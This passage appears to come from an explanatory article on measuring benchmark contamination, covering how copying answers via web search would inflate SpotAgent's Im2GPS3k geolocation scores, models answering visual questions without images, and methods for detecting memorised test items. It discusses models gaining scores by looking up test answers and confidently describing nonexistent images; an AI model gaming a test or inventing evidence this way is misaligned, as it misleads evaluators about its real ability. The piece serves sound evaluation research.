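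The effect of copying on a score depends on three quantities:

- *c*, the share of test items the model looks up
- *L*, its accuracy on those items when it looks them up
- *A*, the accuracy it would otherwise have had on the same items.

Looked-up items contribute c × L to the total score. Without the look-up they would have contributed c × A. The other items contribute the same in both cases, so

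gain = cL − cA = c(L − A)

For a worked example, assume that a model looks up 3% of the photos, about the share of contaminated questions that Han and colleagues found on Humanity's Last Exam, and gets 95% of them right. If those photos are of average difficulty, SpotAgent's overall scores can stand in for *A*. SpotAgent places 14.12% of Im2GPS3k photos within 1 km and 85.75% within 2,500 km, so the gains would be

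- at 1 km: 0.03 × (0.95 − 0.1412) ≈ 2.4 points
- at 2,500 km: 0.03 × (0.95 − 0.8575) ≈ 0.3 points.

Copied coordinates count as correct at every distance threshold, but they should raise a score most at the smallest one, because at 2,500 km the model would usually have been right without them.

As long as the model copies full coordinates, the gain cannot grow with distance, because *L* stays the same while *A* can only rise. If the model looks up only photos it could not locate even roughly without search, *A* is close to zero and the gain is nearly the same at every distance.

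Copying a place name gives a different pattern, because the distance with the largest gain can depend on how specific the name is. If a photo's title names only the city, the model's guess might be within 25 km 95% of the time but within 1 km only 20% of the time. With the same 3% of photos, the model's score would rise by 1.6 points at 25 km and 0.2 points at 1 km. If titles name only a country, the largest gain could come at an even greater distance.

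The formula can also use the gain in score to estimate the share of photos the model looked up. In the four-run example, the names and search together added 2.0 points at 1 km. With the same *L* and *A*, that gain would mean the model looked up about 2.5% of the photos. If the audit found far more look-ups, many of them probably failed or returned answers the model already knew.

### SpotAgent with and without web search

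Jia and colleagues tested SpotAgent on Im2GPS3k with seven combinations of tools. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Tools | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 12.58 | 38.10 | 54.75 | 70.80 | 82.35 |
| Zoom | 11.53 | 36.93 | 54.22 | 71.13 | 83.74 |
| Geocoding | 12.10 | 37.03 | 52.31 | 68.77 | 80.62 |
| Web search and zoom | 12.97 | 38.82 | 56.30 | 71.88 | 82.88 |
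| Geocoding and zoom | 13.68 | 38.07 | 52.49 | 67.00 | 78.11 |
| Web search and geocoding | 13.65 | 38.47 | 54.09 | 69.10 | 80.25 |
| All three | 14.12 | 40.36 | 57.80 | 73.43 | 85.75 |

Three pairs of rows differ only in whether the agent had web search. Jia and colleagues also repeated the run with all three tools, replacing the search provider Tavily with YDC. The next table compares the gains from web search, in percentage points, with the gains the formula predicts for copied coordinates.

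| Comparison | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted for copied coordinates | +2.4 | +1.6 | +1.1 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Web search added to zoom and geocoding | +0.44 | +2.29 | +5.31 | +6.43 | +7.64 |
| The same, with YDC | +0.73 | +1.49 | +4.04 | +5.27 | +5.42 |
| Web search added to zoom | +1.44 | +1.89 | +2.08 | +0.75 | −0.86 |
| Web search added to geocoding | +1.55 | +1.44 | +1.78 | +0.33 | −0.37 |

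When the agent already had zoom and geocoding, web search added 0.44 points at 1 km and 7.64 points at 2,500 km, or about 13 and 229 photos. Copied coordinates would produce the opposite pattern, so these gains suggest that search mainly corrected large mistakes, such as a guess on the wrong continent.

With 2,997 photos, the standard error of SpotAgent's score is about 0.64 points at both 1 km and 2,500 km. The standard error of the difference between two runs is at most about 0.9 points at 1 km and 1.0 at 2,500 km, and probably less because both runs use the same photos. The gain at 2,500 km is therefore clearly real, but the gain at 1 km could be zero or as much as 2 points.

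In the other two comparisons, Jia and colleagues added web search to zoom alone or to geocoding alone. Accuracy rose by about 1.5 points at 1 km and fell slightly at 2,500 km. These results look more like what we would expect from copied coordinates, but none of the ten differences reaches two standard errors, and legitimate searches for shop names could produce the same pattern.

The large gain at 2,500 km may partly reflect an unusually weak comparison run. With geocoding and zoom, SpotAgent scored 78.11% at that distance, lower than with either tool alone. Perhaps it looked up ambiguous place names and accepted a match in the wrong country, and web search helped it avoid that mistake. The YDC result uses the same comparison run, so it isn't independent confirmation. Jia and colleagues give two figures for YDC at 1 km, 14.41% in their table and 14.62% in the text.

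These results can't show whether the file-name shortcut would have worked, because every run used the new names. They cover only two of the four runs in the test, those using random names with search on and off. They are evidence about how search helped after the renaming, and would be a useful comparison if someone ran SpotAgent with the original names.

### Answering without the image

A model can also get a high score without looking anything up if the question's wording suggests the answer. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Mirage*, 2026) tested this by removing the images from six benchmarks of pictures and videos, three of them medical. They left the prompts unchanged, so the models weren't told that anything was missing. The four models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Google's Gemini, kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy.

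The models often described the missing pictures in detail. In a separate test of 200 questions about images that did not exist, the models gave confident descriptions more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro invented one from Texas. A model's reasoning can therefore include convincing visual details even without an image, so the text of a trajectory doesn't prove that the model used the image.

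The researchers call the share of accuracy that remains the "mirage score":

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The mirage score exaggerates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 70% with images would have a mirage score of 71% if it guessed at random without them. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of the questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, correctly without images and 61.5% with them, which also gives a mirage score of 71%. If each question has five options, random guessing would get 20% right. Subtracting that 20% from both figures lowers the mirage score to 57%, which is still high.

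Asadi and colleagues state that the models' accuracy without images was in every case higher than the accuracy they gained from having them. By their own counts, this is false for Gemini 3 Pro, at least in the runs they used to filter the benchmarks. It answered 32.1% of MicroVQA correctly without images and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points. The same is true, by a smaller margin, on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM.

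When researchers removed the images from test questions, GPT-5.1 usually scored lower if they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than if they said nothing. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, it did better without the warning in 23 of 30 subjects and worse in five. A tester who warns the model may therefore underestimate how much of its normal score depends on the text.

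Asadi and colleagues' remedy, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. This left only 23–26% of the questions in three benchmarks. Many of the removed questions may have been good ones that a model guessed correctly. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of questions. The filter also keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, which may explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. They therefore recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

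A model can answer a question without the image because of contamination, but also because the wording gives enough information or because it guessed correctly. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of questions in a test of reasoning about text in images without seeing the images. Many of these questions included all the information needed to answer them. After setting those aside, the researchers suspected contamination in 10% of one 482-question set and about 5% of another with 330 questions, though some of the remaining answers could have been lucky guesses.

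A model may also use the image but need very little of it. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that seven open models fell to nearly chance without an image but lost much less accuracy when the researchers covered or blurred most of it. When they blacked out the object a question asked about, Qwen3-VL-8B still answered that it was present 94% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 99% for the original pictures. The object's outline and surroundings may have been enough to identify it. A tester can use the same method in geolocation by covering the shop sign that a model cites as its evidence. If the answer doesn't change, the model probably had another source for it.

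Without the image, a model should have almost no information about where an Im2GPS3k photo was taken, because the question is the same for every photo. A model that always answered "London" would get a small share right. Any score well above that would mean that the file name or something else in the prompt revealed locations.

### Patterns a model could learn

A no-image run shows what a model can already answer without looking, but not what it could learn to answer from patterns in the benchmark. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) measure the latter with the Test-set Stress-Test, which they introduce in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They divide the questions into five groups, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this with each group as the test group, so every question is answered by a model that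 wasn't trained on it.

The table compares the text-only model, Qwen2-7B, before and after this training. Most scores are the average probability Qwen2-7B gave to the correct option. The last column shows how often GPT-4o chose the right option without the image. A dash means the researchers report no result.

| Benchmark | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Change (points) | GPT-4o without images (%) |
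|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | – |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

The questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench are written from templates, and their answers follow patterns. For instance, more than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". The model learned almost nothing useful from MMMU, the benchmark from which MMMU-Pro was developed, yet GPT-4o correctly answered over half of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without images. It probably used general knowledge, or possibly had seen the questions in training.

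A small gain doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of patterns, since a stronger model might find more. Questions about the same scene can also end up in different groups, where one can reveal the answer to another. When Brown and colleagues kept each scene's questions together, the gain on VSI-Bench fell only slightly, to 17.0 points.

A tester could adapt this method to photos by training a model on file names and coordinates alone. If the model could then predict where other photos were taken, the names would contain location information that is usable even without a search. A Flickr user ID in the file names might reveal that two photos came from the same person, who may have taken both in the same city. Putting all of each photographer's photos in either the training set or the test set would show whether anything else in the names helps.

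### Memorised images

A tester can look for memorised test items by changing details that should not affect the answer. Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) do this with their MM-Detect method in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*. For multiple-choice questions, they shuffle the options so that the correct one moves. For captioned images, they translate the caption into Chinese and back, remove a keyword, and ask the model to fill it in. A model that does much better on the original version may have memorised it.

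MM-Detect was tested on models deliberately trained on test questions from ScienceQA, a science benchmark. Shuffling the answer options lowered these models' accuracy by 2.1 to 3.4 points but hardly affected a model that hadn't been trained on the questions. The leaked questions had raised accuracy by about 9 points, so most of the gain remained after shuffling. MM-Detect can reveal contamination, but the drop it measures understates how much a score is inflated.

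Among the twelve models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the largest drops on ScienceQA, at 5.3 points on the training questions and 2.4 on the test questions. The researchers acknowledge that the method can miss contamination if a model can still answer the changed questions.

A stronger test changes the question or image so that the correct answer is different. Anthropic did this with the chart benchmark CharXiv Reasoning. It had removed training images that matched benchmark images by perceptual hash, but most of the questions were still in the training data with their answers. Staff rewrote 100 items, for example by asking about the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the new versions than on the originals. This suggests that memorised answers contributed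 little to the original scores, unless the new versions were easier.

Anthropic left MMMU-Pro out of the same system card because it could not use this method to measure how much contamination affected the score. It found a large fraction of the benchmark's images in the training data, mainly through textbooks, homework-help sites and collections of documents. Few of the questions had obvious variants of equal difficulty, and testing only the charts and figures would have biased the result. The omission therefore doesn't show whether the effect of contamination was large or small.

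A search of the training data can also produce false alarms. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, compared medical test images with 1.85 million figures from published papers. On one benchmark, 19.8% of the images had an extremely close match according to one image-comparison model, and 4.2% according to a stricter one. The researchers inspected the 20 images flagged by the stricter model and found similar scans of different patients, with at most one possible copy. Two of their other detection methods also flagged BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model that was very unlikely to have trained on the medical benchmarks. Running a detection method on a model that cannot have seen the test data is a useful way to check for false alarms.

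Landmark photos could cause the same kind of false alarm, because many people photograph the same building from the same spot. To test whether a model has memorised the photos in Im2GPS3k, a tester could take new, unpublished photos with similar views at a sample of the locations, then run the model on the new photos and the originals with search off. If the new photos show the same clues and the places have not changed much, a model that recognises the places should do about equally well on both sets, and one that does much better on the originals may have memorised them.
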